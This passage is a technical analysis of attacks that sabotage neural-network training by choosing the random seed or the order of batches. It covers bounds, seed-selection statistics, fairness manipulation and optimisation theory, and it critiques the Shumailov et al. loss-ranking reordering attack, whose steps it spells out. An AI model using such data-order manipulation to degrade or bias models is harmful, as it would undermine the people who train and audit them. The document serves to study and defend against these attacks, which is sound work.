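The penalty in London's bound from the previous section is a factor of √(χ² + 1). If the attacker draws k honest orders, trains a model on each, and keeps the one with the highest score, then χ² + 1 = k²/(2k − 1), or about k/2. For k = 1,000, the bound grows by a factor of about 22, which makes most bounds useless.

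A second theorem of London's has a much milder penalty. With probability at least 1 − p, every Q satisfies

gap ≤ s + √( 2 · (KL + ln(2/p)) · ((M + 2ns)²/n + 4Tr²) )

As before, s is the stability under P, M the largest possible loss, n the number of training examples and T the number of updates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over orders drawn from Q. The new quantity r is the most the loss can change when one of the T random draws changes. If an attacker tries k orders and keeps the best, KL = ln k − 1 + 1/k, which is only 5.9 for k = 1,000.

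Suppose M and the constants that describe the loss are all 1, and training makes 50,000 single-example updates on 50,000 examples, with p = 0.05. The bound is then 8 points without selection, 13 points for the best of 1,000 orders, and 20 points for the best of 2^32. Fixing one draw adds ln 50,000 = 10.8 units of KL, so choosing among 2^32 orders adds about as much as fixing which two examples come first.

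This theorem has stricter requirements. P must draw the example for each update independently, so an ordinary shuffle doesn't qualify, and r must be small, roughly 1/T. London proved that r is small when the learning rate falls over time and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. It was unknown whether r can be small without strong convexity, which neural networks lack. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to learners that draw pairs of examples.

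London's experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the penalty reflects a real loss of generalisation. When his sampler favoured difficult images more strongly, training error fell faster but test accuracy dropped, a sign that the order caused overfitting.

### The best of k runs

The bounds above cover the worst case, and the typical gain from selection is smaller. If the scores of trained models follow a normal distribution, k scores all fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score is below x. For k = 1,000, the best score is then on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

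In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Each run took 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The table applies the normal calculation to these accuracy figures.

| Seeds tried | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain in points | Processor time |
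|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.89 | 83 hours |
| 2^32 | 6.3 | 1.45 | 4,100 years |

For 10,000 seeds, this predicts a maximum of 90.91% and a minimum of 89.13%. Picard found 90.83% and 89.01%. The last row is less certain because real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean.

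The gain is well below the margins from the union bound because that bound allows for the models' scores fluctuating independently. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same difficult images, so their scores rise and fall together.

Each further step also costs ten times as much as the one before and gains less. For large models, even the first steps are expensive. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) quotes about $450,000 for training one model of GPT-3's quality, so choosing among 1,000 would cost $450 million. Searching for a seed whose data order has a chosen property takes much less computation, because the attacker only has to run the shuffle. The credit-scoring company that wants ten rich men and ten poor women at the start can test a seed without training a model.

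### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but he compared them on a single test set, where a model can do well by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked this by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the luckiest runs exceeded 95%.

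He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Jordan also estimated how much the networks' true accuracy varies. If each network's mistakes on different images were independent, accuracy on this test set would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149, so the standard deviation of true accuracy would be only about 0.033 points. An attacker who keeps the best of 1,000 such runs would raise the reported accuracy by about 0.5 points and the true accuracy by about 0.02. Sabotage by the same method would hardly work either, since even the network with the lowest true accuracy among 1,000 would be only about 0.1 points below average.

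Jordan derived a formula for binary classification that an auditor can use without retraining a model. When true accuracy barely varies between seeds, the standard deviation of their test accuracy is roughly √(error/2m), where m is the number of test examples. With 10% error on 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points, so choosing the best of 1,000 seeds would inflate the score by about 0.7 points.

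Some training is less stable. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. An attacker who chooses the larger model's seed can therefore make it several points more or less accurate on new data.

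The training seed also affects the measured quality of image generators. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares models trained with 25 different seeds by FID, a score that falls as generated images become statistically closer to real ones. The models' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, and scores varied 3.2 times as much between training seeds as between repeated samples from one model.

Certified robustness varies far more between seeds. A network is certified as locally robust on an input if a proof shows that no small change to the input would alter the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. The correlation between results on two test sets was 96.3% for handwritten digits but 45.5% for images of frost on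 Mars, so a seed chosen for its certified robustness may or may not keep its advantage on new images.

### Behaviour that the test set does not measure

The union bound limits the gap between measured and true accuracy, but it doesn't restrict which of several equally accurate models the attacker chooses. Those models can behave very differently on inputs missing from the test set.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of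 Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and in how the software formed the batches. Some of the models had learned to use syntax, and others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify all of them correctly with either of two rules, checking the nesting or just counting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but are not properly nested.

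Li and colleagues trained networks with 18 combinations of network size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order in each. All networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. In the most extreme cases, changing only the data order or only the initial weights moved accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. With some settings, an attacker therefore needs to try only three data orders to get a network that follows a different rule.

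Depth and weight decay mattered more than the seed, though, and no single-layer network learned to check nesting, whatever its seed. An attacker who picks the seed can therefore choose only among the rules that the declared settings make possible. The task was also artificial, designed so that two rules fit the training data perfectly, and the researchers expect random variation to matter less in larger models.

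### Fairness between groups

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of people. Ganesh and colleagues trained small networks on census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, then compared the error rates for women and men. Their main measure, average odds, is the mean of the differences between the two groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. It varied widely from run to run, while overall performance stayed fairly steady.

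To find the cause, they trained 50 networks with the same sequence of shuffles but different initial weights, and another 50 with the same initial weights but different shuffles. They tracked average odds from epoch 100 to epoch 300, well after accuracy had settled. The curves of different runs had an average correlation of 0.94 when the shuffles were the same, but only 0.04 when the initial weights were the same and the shuffles differed. The pattern held for another census task and for photographs of faces, and across several batch sizes, learning rates and network sizes. Dropout weakened it slightly.

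The order matters so much because predictions for small groups are unstable. High-income women were the smallest group in the data, and the share whose predictions changed during those epochs was almost twice that of any other group.

The most recent batches had nearly all the influence on a network's fairness. Ganesh and colleagues further trained 1,000 saved networks with different training histories on the same sequence of batches. Within an epoch, the networks' fairness scores had become similar. A sequence copied from an unusually fair epoch made all the networks fairer, and one from an unfair epoch made them all less fair.

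In a single run, the scores after successive epochs were distributed almost exactly like the final scores of 200 separate runs. Someone who can choose when to stop training can therefore compare 50 epochs of one run, which takes much less computation than training 50 networks. An attacker who can resume from a saved network with a new seed needs to repeat only the last of the 300 epochs for each attempt.

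Fairness tests on the finished model can detect such a choice, but they use fewer examples. If the test set contains 500 people from a group, the 95% margin for that group's error rate is 6 percentage points with an honestly chosen seed and 16 if the attacker chose a 32-bit seed after seeing the data.

An attacker who controls the permutation can set the order of the training examples directly, without searching through seeds. Ganesh and colleagues filled the last part of one epoch with batches in which low-earning women outnumbered high-earning women three to one, and moved the leftover examples to the beginning, so every example still appeared once. That single epoch made networks less fair, with little effect on overall accuracy, even when training included one of two standard methods for reducing bias.

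### Which draws the seed controls

Researchers disagree about which of the random draws matters most. Ganesh and colleagues found that data order was the dominant influence on fairness, while Li and colleagues found that order and initial weights were about equally influential. For image classifiers, Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights can produce as much variation as changing the whole seed, depending on the length of training. Where this holds, an attacker who controls any one draw can use it to get a different outcome without changing the data order.

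A training script's seed may not control every random draw. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports results for three seeds that all used the same batch order. The seed set the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the generator that shuffled the data. An attacker who chose that seed would have no control over the batch order, and the reported variation between seeds excludes any variation that different orders would have added.

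### Language models

There is little evidence from pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on general text, because each run is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the software packed documents into batches.

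Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but differed in their individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Between models of the same size, κ settled at about 0.5. An attacker would therefore gain little average accuracy by choosing the seed, but could select one for the model's answers to particular questions.

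Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers in accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, and their loss spiked during training. Someone who wanted to waste a competitor's computing budget could look for such a seed, although they would have to pay for the trial runs first. Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between seeds, but the researchers suspect that unreliable tests explain this better than real differences between the models.

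Trying many seeds takes less compute when fine-tuning an existing model than when training one from scratch. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), only the seed changed between runs, and it set the order of the data and the initial values of a small set of added weights. Scores on a 1,000-question test varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 points that the choice of questions would explain. In *LODESTAR*, three seeds that changed only the grouping and order of the training questions gave average scores from 0.5283 to 0.5390, a range about ten times the change from repeating a run with the same seed.

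## How batch order changes the trained weights

How much an attacker gains by setting the permutation directly, instead of searching through seeds, depends on how strongly batch order affects the trained weights. Each example contributes one gradient per epoch under any permutation. At a constant learning rate, the order matters only because each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier batches have changed.

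### One epoch of updates

Let g_j be the gradient of batch j at θ_1, the weights at the start of an epoch. Let H_j be the curvature of that batch's loss, the rate at which its gradient changes as the weights change. (With many weights, H_j is a matrix, the Hessian.) The first update moves the weights by −ηg_1. The second batch's gradient is then about g_2 − ηH_2g_1 instead of g_2, so after two updates

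θ_3 ≈ θ_1 − η(g_1 + g_2) + η² H_2 g_1

Shumailov and colleagues carry the same calculation through all N batches:

θ_{N+1} = θ_1 − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + terms of order N³η³

The η term is the same in every order because it adds up the same gradients. The η² term multiplies each batch's curvature by the gradients of the batches before it, so it changes with the order. If batch k comes immediately before batch j, swapping them changes the resulting weights by about η²(H_k g_j − H_j g_k).

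If the learning rate falls during the epoch, the order affects the η term as well. The earlier example with values of +1 and −1 relied entirely on this, because its loss had no curvature.

The expansion is accurate only when ηN times the curvature is well below 1. In their CIFAR-100 runs, Shumailov and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,563 batches per epoch, so ηN was about 156. For such a run, the formula explains how batch order affects the weights, but it can't predict the size of the effect unless the curvature is tiny.

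### A two-batch example

In a simple example, a model has one weight, θ, and trains on two batches. Batch A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and batch B has the loss 3(θ + 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = −1. The curvatures are 1 and 3, and the average of the two losses is lowest at θ = −0.5. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1.

- A, then B: the gradient of A is −1, which moves the weight to 0.1. The gradient of B is now 3.3, so the weight ends at −0.23.
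- B, then A: the gradient of B is 3, which moves the weight to −0.3. The gradient of A is now −1.3, so the weight ends at −0.17.

The η term is −0.2 in both orders. The η² term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 when A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = +0.03 when B comes first, so it accounts for the whole difference.

If every epoch uses the same order, the weight at the end of each epoch settles at −0.62 with A first and at −0.46 with B first. Both runs then alternate between these two values, because ABAB and BABA differ only in where they start and stop. The final weight is closer to the minimum of whichever batch came last. With η = 0.01 the two final weights are much closer together, at −0.511 and −0.496.

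An attacker who controls batch order can shift the weight further when an epoch has more batches. Suppose an epoch contains 100 copies of A and 100 copies of B. At η = 0.1, serving every A before every B leaves the weight at −1, and the reverse order leaves it at +1, because each block is long enough for the weight to reach that block's minimum. An honest shuffle would leave it around −0.5, typically within 0.25. At η = 0.001, the two sorted orders leave it at −0.57 and −0.42. The effect therefore depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches, so even a small learning rate may allow a large shift in a long epoch.

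### The limit for convex losses

Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, proved a limit on what any permutation can do when the losses are convex. Suppose the curvature of every batch's loss lies between α and β, with α above 0, and η is at most 1/β. Let G² be the average squared length of the batch gradients at the true minimum, and let d_K be the distance from that minimum after K epochs. Then

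d_K² ≤ (1 − ηα)^{NK} · d_0² + η² β N² G² / α

The first term vanishes as training goes on. The second limits how far from the minimum a malicious order can keep the weights, and this limit shrinks in proportion to η. In the two-batch example, α = 1, β = 3 and G = 1.5, so the limit is 0.52 at η = 0.1 and 0.052 at η = 0.01. The largest actual distances are 0.12 and 0.011, respectively.

The proof works because the batch gradients at the true minimum add up to zero. If those gradients stayed constant, weights starting at the minimum would move away during the epoch and return to it after the last batch. Mishchenko and colleagues show that the real weights stay close to this loop. They state the result for one order repeated every epoch, but the proof handles each epoch separately and does not depend on the repetition. The same limit therefore applies to an attacker who picks a new order each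 epoch after looking at the weights. It also applies if the attacker regroups examples into different batches of equal size, provided that α, β and G hold for the new batches.

The next table compares this limit with the limits for honest sampling once the first term has vanished. The last column assumes 1,563 batches, η = 0.0001, and α = β = G = 1.

| How training picks batches | Squared distance, at most | Distance, at most |
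|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 2ηG²/α | 0.014 |
| Random shuffle, once or every epoch | η²βNG²/(2α) | 0.0028 |
| Any permutation | η²βN²G²/α | 0.16 |
| Attacker may repeat or omit batches | No limit that shrinks with η | – |

The limit for the worst permutation is about 56 times the limit for an honest shuffle. Known lower bounds confirm the extra factor of N, up to constants and logarithms. When Mishchenko and colleagues trained logistic regression on three standard datasets, shuffling once worked about as well as shuffling every epoch, but not shuffling at all was much worse. After sampling 500,000 permutations of one dataset, they judged the chance of randomly drawing such a bad order to be negligible.

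If the losses are convex but may be flat in places, so that α = 0, the corresponding theorem for a fixed order requires η to be below about 1/(Nβ). Until recently, the best theorems for honest shuffling had a similar restriction. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed it for fresh random shuffles. With η up to 1/(6β), the expected excess loss of the averaged weights is at most, up to constants,

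D²/(ηNK) + min(1, ηNβ) · ηG²

where D is the starting distance from the minimum. Independent draws give the same expression without the min factor, so up to constants shuffling is never worse. Liu's proof compares a run with one in which two positions in the permutation have been swapped. An honest shuffle is equally likely to produce either order, but an attacker isn't. No theorem of this kind can hold for every permutation. With enough copies of A and B, serving them in two blocks drags the weight all the way to each batch's own minimum, however small the learning rate.

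### When the gradients are biased

To explain why their attacks work, Shumailov and colleagues start from a standard convergence bound. One update lowers the loss by about η times the overlap between the served gradient and the full gradient, less a correction of at most βη²/2 times the squared length of the served gradient. Adding this up over t updates gives

smallest ‖∇L̂(θ_k)‖² ≤ (L̂(θ_1) − L̂*)/(ηt) + (βη/2) · E‖∇L̂_{i_k}(θ_k)‖² − E[∇L̂(θ_k) · b_k]

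L̂ is the average loss over the training set, L̂* is its lowest possible value, i_k is the batch served at update k, and E averages over the updates and any random choices. The bias b_k is the expected gradient of the served batch minus the full gradient. When batches are drawn honestly and independently, b_k = 0. Longer training shrinks the first term, and a smaller learning rate η shrinks the second. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the third term does not depend on η or t in any obvious way. An attacker can make it large by serving batches that make b_k point in the opposite direction to the full gradient.

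A larger upper bound means only that the theorem no longer guarantees success; training may still succeed. For batch replacement, though, the argument is sound. In the two-batch example, suppose the attacker serves A at random nine times out of ten. With a small learning rate η, the weight settles near 0.5, where the served gradients average to zero. The full gradient there is 2 and the bias is −2, so the third term is +4, which equals the squared gradient that training fails to remove, even if η is reduced further.

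Under a permutation, the bias largely cancels. If the weights stayed fixed during an epoch, the other batches would offset each batch's deviation from the full gradient by the end of it. The remaining bias comes only from the weights changing within the epoch. Once the two-batch run has settled into its cycle, the third term averages −0.23 at η = 0.1 and −0.023 at η = 0.01. It shrinks with the learning rate, and its negative sign makes the bound tighter. But the cancellation fails if the weights change a lot within an epoch, as they do with 100 copies of each batch at η = 0.1. Shumailov and colleagues' argument therefore applies to reordering and reshuffling only when ηN is large.

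Shumailov and colleagues' test on linear regression fits this account. They generated points from y = 2x + 17 plus noise, then trained a slope and an intercept on one example at a time, sorted by error. The two weights circled the best values without reaching them. Raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00005 made one weight oscillate much more widely, and using larger batches damped the oscillations. They conclude that the weakness lies in the optimisation method, not in the size of neural networks. That is right for a constant learning rate, but if the rate fell slowly towards zero, the weights would converge even on sorted examples, provided each example still appeared once per epoch.

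### Sorting by gradient

Shumailov and colleagues also work out when sorting the batches is certain to increase the η² term. They consider a single weight and treat the batch gradients as independent draws with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. They assume each batch's curvature lies between m and M, both positive.

In a random order, the average of H_j g_k over all pairs lies between mμ and Mμ. If the attacker serves the largest gradients first, the earlier batch in every pair has the larger gradient. For normally distributed gradients, the larger of two draws averages μ + σ/√π, so the sorted average is at least m(μ + σ/√π). This exceeds anything a random order gives on average when

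σ/μ ≥ √π · (M/m − 1)

The printed theorem has the constant on the wrong side, but the proof and the closing summary lead to this form. If all batches have the same curvature, the condition always holds. If the largest curvature is twice the smallest, the spread of the gradients must be at least 1.8 times their mean. If it is ten times the smallest, the spread must be at least 16 times the mean. The condition is easier to meet late in training, when the mean gradient approaches zero.

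Averaging over 32 random examples reduces σ by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, and leaves μ unchanged. An attacker who can only reorder finished batches is limited to this smaller spread, but one who can regroup the examples can put similar ones together and keep most of the original spread. Shumailov and colleagues give this as the reason reshuffling did more damage than reordering in their experiments.

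The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger η² term does not always mean a worse model. In this setting, the term undoes part of the epoch's progress of ηNμ. With equal curvature m, the fraction undone is about (ηNm/2)(1 + σ/(μ√π)), which may be small. Calculating the η² term directly takes a lot of computation, so the attacks use a cruder method than the theory and sort by loss, assuming that large errors produce large gradients.

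In the same model, an attacker gains much more by choosing the permutation than by choosing the seed. With 1,563 batches of equal curvature, sorting them moves the η² term about 39 standard deviations from its average over honest shuffles, while the best of 2^32 seeds moves it about 6.3.

### Effects that cancel and effects that add up

The trained weights also depend on whether the batch order changes from one epoch to the next. In *The Order Is The Message*, Jordan LeDoux examines one term of the expansion, −ηH_B g_A, which is the change that training on batch A makes to the gradient of batch B. LeDoux argues that if the batches are reshuffled every epoch, these changes point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. If the order repeats, they point in consistent directions and their sum grows in proportion to the number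 of steps.

The two-batch example is consistent with this. At η = 0.01, the choice of order shifts the weight up or down by 0.0003 each epoch, and about 96% of any earlier displacement remains after the next epoch. Repeating one order builds up a displacement of 0.0076, about 25 times the shift from a single epoch, before the pull of the loss balances further shifts. Choosing the order at random each epoch gives a typical displacement of 0.0011.

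Fresh shuffling, however, cancels only each order's deviation from the average η² term, not the average itself. In a random order, each of two batches is equally likely to come first, so the average is half the sum of H_j g_k over all pairs, which is generally not zero. At η = 0.1, the freshly shuffled weight fluctuates around −0.54 instead of −0.5. LeDoux credits Smith and colleagues (2021) with showing that this kind of term acts as an implicit regulariser, like an extra penalty in the loss.

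This cancellation further limits an attacker who chooses the seed, because one seed produces a different shuffle each epoch. If nothing pulled the weights back, the best of 2^32 seeds would move them about 63 single-epoch standard deviations over 100 epochs, whereas sorting every epoch would move them about 3,900.

LeDoux's growth rates are heuristic because they assume that gradients and curvatures stay similar from step to step. The growth also stops in a convex problem, as the example shows. It can continue for longer in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and neural networks have many such directions. The same mechanism operates with other optimisers, which may strengthen it. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the next one, so pushes in the same direction accumulate. Adam, a common optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, takes larger steps where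 gradients are small but consistent.

### Orders better than random

A trainer can also use a non-random order to speed up training, so departing from a uniform shuffle isn't in itself a sign of an attack. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021) showed in *Permutation-Based SGD* that, for a single weight with convex batch losses, a strongly convex average and smoothly varying curvature, some sequence of permutations makes the error fall exponentially with the number of epochs. With more weights, this isn't possible in general. They constructed quadratic losses for which, at a constant learning rate, every sequence of permutations leaves a squared error of at least order 1/(N³K²).

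They also proposed a simple improvement called FlipFlop, which runs every second epoch in the reverse of the previous order. Later updates partly undo earlier ones, so batches near the start of an epoch have less effect on the weights, and reversing the order evens this out. For strongly convex quadratics and a single initial shuffle, FlipFlop improves the squared error from order 1/(NK²) to order 1/(N²K²) + 1/(NK⁴), ignoring logarithms. In the two-batch example at η = 0.01, FlipFlop keeps the end-of-epoch weight between −0.5036 and −0.5039, whichever order came last.

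According to LeDoux's summary, GraB, an algorithm by Lu and colleagues (2022), uses gradients saved from the previous epoch to build an order that keeps the gradients as balanced as possible throughout the epoch. It provably converges faster than random reshuffling, and did so in tests on images and text. An attacker could run the same calculation with the opposite aim and keep the gradients unbalanced for as long as possible. Stability guarantees for orders chosen without looking at the data don't cover even the benign version of GraB.

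### Losses with several minima

The loss of a neural network has many minima, and a small change to the weights at the right moment can decide which one training reaches. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its average loss over two batches is (θ² − 1)²/4, which has equally good minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum at 0. The loss on batch A is this average minus θ, and the loss on batch B is the average plus θ. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1. One epoch of A then B leaves the weight at about +0.01, while B then A leaves it at about −0.01. Further epochs in the same order amplify the difference until the weights settle at about +0.94 and −0.94.

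A smaller learning rate delays this divergence but does not prevent it for a run that starts exactly on the hilltop. It also narrows the range of starting weights for which the batch order, rather than the starting weight itself, decides the outcome. This range extends about 0.05 on either side of the hilltop at η = 0.1 and 0.005 at η = 0.01.

LeDoux expects a network to be most sensitive to order while it is forming a feature, before the relevant weights have settled into one solution. Since features may form at different times, checking only the first epochs would not be enough. His experiment involved a single learned representation, so it could not test whether different features have separate sensitive periods.

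Mishchenko and colleagues prove a result for non-convex losses under any fixed order. It guarantees that training comes close to a point where the loss is flat, but it doesn't determine which one. It requires the learning rate η to be at most 1/(√8 · Nβ). With N = 1,563 batches and η = 0.1, this condition holds only if β is below 0.0023. The theorem therefore sets no useful limit on the damage a malicious permutation can do to networks trained at ordinary learning rates.

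## What reordering attacks achieved in experiments

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a malicious data order damages a neural network. Shumailov and colleagues ran the main ones, attacking two image classifiers and a text classifier. The order may not have caused all of the drop in accuracy they reported.

### The loss-ranking attack

The hostile code sits between the software that assembles batches and the network that trains on them. The attacker can't see the network, so they train a surrogate model alongside it and use the surrogate's losses to estimate the network's.

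1. During the first epoch, the code passes every batch on unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains the surrogate on it.
2. Before the second epoch, it computes the surrogate's loss on every stored item and sorts the items by loss. For batch reordering, an item is a whole batch. For batch reshuffling, it is a single example, and the code groups the sorted examples into new batches.
3. Each time the training program asks for a batch, the code fetches the genuine one, throws it away, and delivers the next one from its own list. The target and the surrogate both train on it.
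4. When the list runs out, the code ranks everything again with the updated surrogate and starts the next epoch.

Shumailov and colleagues tried four orders. The table shows each one for eight items, numbered from lowest loss (1) to highest (8).

| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low–high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High–low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 8 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

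Under reshuffling, the oscillating orders alternate between batches of hard and easy examples. With batches of 32, the inward order starts with the 32 hardest examples, then the 32 easiest, and so on.

The surrogate can be much weaker than the target. For CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a 1990s design with about 60,000. Shumailov and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better surrogate should rank the examples more accurately. However, in a separate comparison, reshuffling with the surrogate's losses worked as well as with the target's own, so a better surrogate might add little.

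Choosing the seed is not enough for the loss-ranking attack, which needs an order that follows the surrogate's losses from epoch to epoch. Almost certainly no seed would produce such an order. A reader suggested using the seed in the comments on *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), after another doubted that anyone could change the order of the data without also being able to change the data. The reader replied that an attacker could propose a code change that sets a fixed seed, supposedly to make training more reproducible.

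### Accuracy under attack

Shumailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They also trained ResNet-50, a larger network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes. They trained a small text classifier for 50 epochs on AGNews, a collection of news stories on four topics. For each run, they reported results from the epoch with the best test loss. The table gives percentages for batches of 32.

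| Training order | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, test | AGNews, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | 95.51 | 90.51 | 75.56 | 90.87 |
| Reordered, low–high | 99.58 | 79.07 | 54.04 | 90.35 |
| Reordered, high–low | 99.44 | 79.65 | 51.48 | 91.80 |
| Reordered, inward | 99.60 | 78.18 | 51.78 | 91.10 |
| Reordered, outward | 99.37 | 78.65 | 53.05 | 90.92 |
| Reshuffled, low–high | 20.22 | 30.09 | 20.48 | 59.28 |
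| Reshuffled, high–low | 23.39 | 31.04 | 21.15 | 56.54 |
| Reshuffled, inward | 22.85 | 28.94 | 31.38 | 89.23 |
| Reshuffled, outward | 17.44 | 26.13 | 18.00 | 65.85 |

These figures understate the damage reshuffling did to the image classifiers, because the networks' best epoch was the first, before the attacker began reordering the data. The test accuracy of 26–31% on CIFAR-10 was therefore reached after one epoch of normal training. In almost all later epochs, the networks did about as well as random guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

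Some of the other reshuffling figures are hard to explain. Shumailov and colleagues say the AGNews results also come from the first epoch, before the attack began, yet these results range from 57% to 89%. They report training accuracies of 96–100% for the reshuffled CIFAR-100 runs, far higher than a network could plausibly reach in one epoch, so the training and test figures probably come from different epochs.

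The table appears to show a single run for each condition. The error bars in the paper's plots show how accuracy varied between batches, not between runs. In the large seed experiments of Picard and Jordan, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Chance could therefore explain the AGNews reordering results, which differ from the honest run by between −0.5 and +0.9 points, but not a loss of 11 points, unless this setup was far less stable.

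### Why reordering lowered accuracy

Reordering made the CIFAR-10 networks more accurate on their training images and less accurate on new ones, widening the gap from 5 percentage points to 20 or 21. This suggests overfitting rather than merely hindered learning, which should have lowered both accuracies. The attack's design may explain the overfitting, for reasons that have little to do with order.

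Shumailov and colleagues augmented the images with random crops and rotations. Over 100 epochs, a run without the attack can therefore train the network on up to 100 versions of each of the 50,000 images, or 5 million in total. The attack stores the batches it receives in the first epoch and replays them in later epochs. If the software crops and rotates the images before the attack stores them, the network trains on the same 50,000 altered images 100 times.

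The paper's appendix supports this reading. Shumailov and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker collects the data afresh every epoch, which they say recalculates the random crops and rotations. The main runs must therefore have reused the old ones. With fresh data, reordering barely lowered test accuracy, which was 90.2%, against 90.5% for honest training.

This comparison doesn't establish the cause, because collecting the data afresh also changes which images share a batch. The published tables lack the necessary control, a run that replays the stored batches in random order. If that run also reached only about 79%, the malicious order would have contributed nothing. Without it, frozen augmentation is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. The order may still matter, because small shifts can add up over many epochs when the batches stay the same, as they did in the two-batch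 example.

The other datasets fit the hypothesis. AGNews is a text dataset, so it has no images to crop or rotate, and reordering barely changed accuracy on it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so augmentation should matter more there. Reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 22 to 24 points. But the three tests also used different networks and training settings.

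If frozen augmentation was the cause, the attack worked through control of the augmentation, and its success depends heavily on where the hostile code runs. An attacker who swaps image files on a disk acts before the software crops and rotates them, and would gain little from reordering batches. But if the attacker controls the code that fetches finished batches in advance, replaying old batches in any order, even a random one, could cause the whole loss without a surrogate model.

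### Why reshuffling caused a collapse

When the attacker collected fresh data every epoch, the reshuffled CIFAR-10 networks trained with batches of 32 still reached only about 11–35% accuracy, so frozen augmentation does not explain the collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to the order of the examples. Sorting puts examples with similar losses in the same batch, so each update follows a gradient that represents the whole dataset poorly. In their linear regression test, the model overfitted to the current batch, and they observed a similar effect in neural networks. By the end of a sorted epoch, a network might have adapted to the last examples at the expense of the rest.

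Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, may have made this worse. It rescales the values inside the network to a common mean and spread. During training it calculates the mean and spread from the current batch, but during testing it uses running averages saved from training. The two are similar when batches are random, but they can be very different when every batch contains only easy or only hard images. The network may then learn to rely on statistics that it won't have at test time.

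The running averages also depend mostly on the latest batches. With PyTorch's default setting, each new batch contributes 10%, so the last 22 batches account for 90% of the average. In a low–high epoch, those batches contain the 704 images with the highest losses. A network that uses the resulting averages on ordinary test images might do no better than guessing, even if its weights still contained much of what it had learned.

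Shumailov and colleagues do not discuss batch normalisation, so this is also a hypothesis. An easy test would be to keep the weights fixed, recalculate the running averages from randomly chosen training images, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy recovered, most of the damage would be in a few thousand saved averages, which the victim could repair in minutes.

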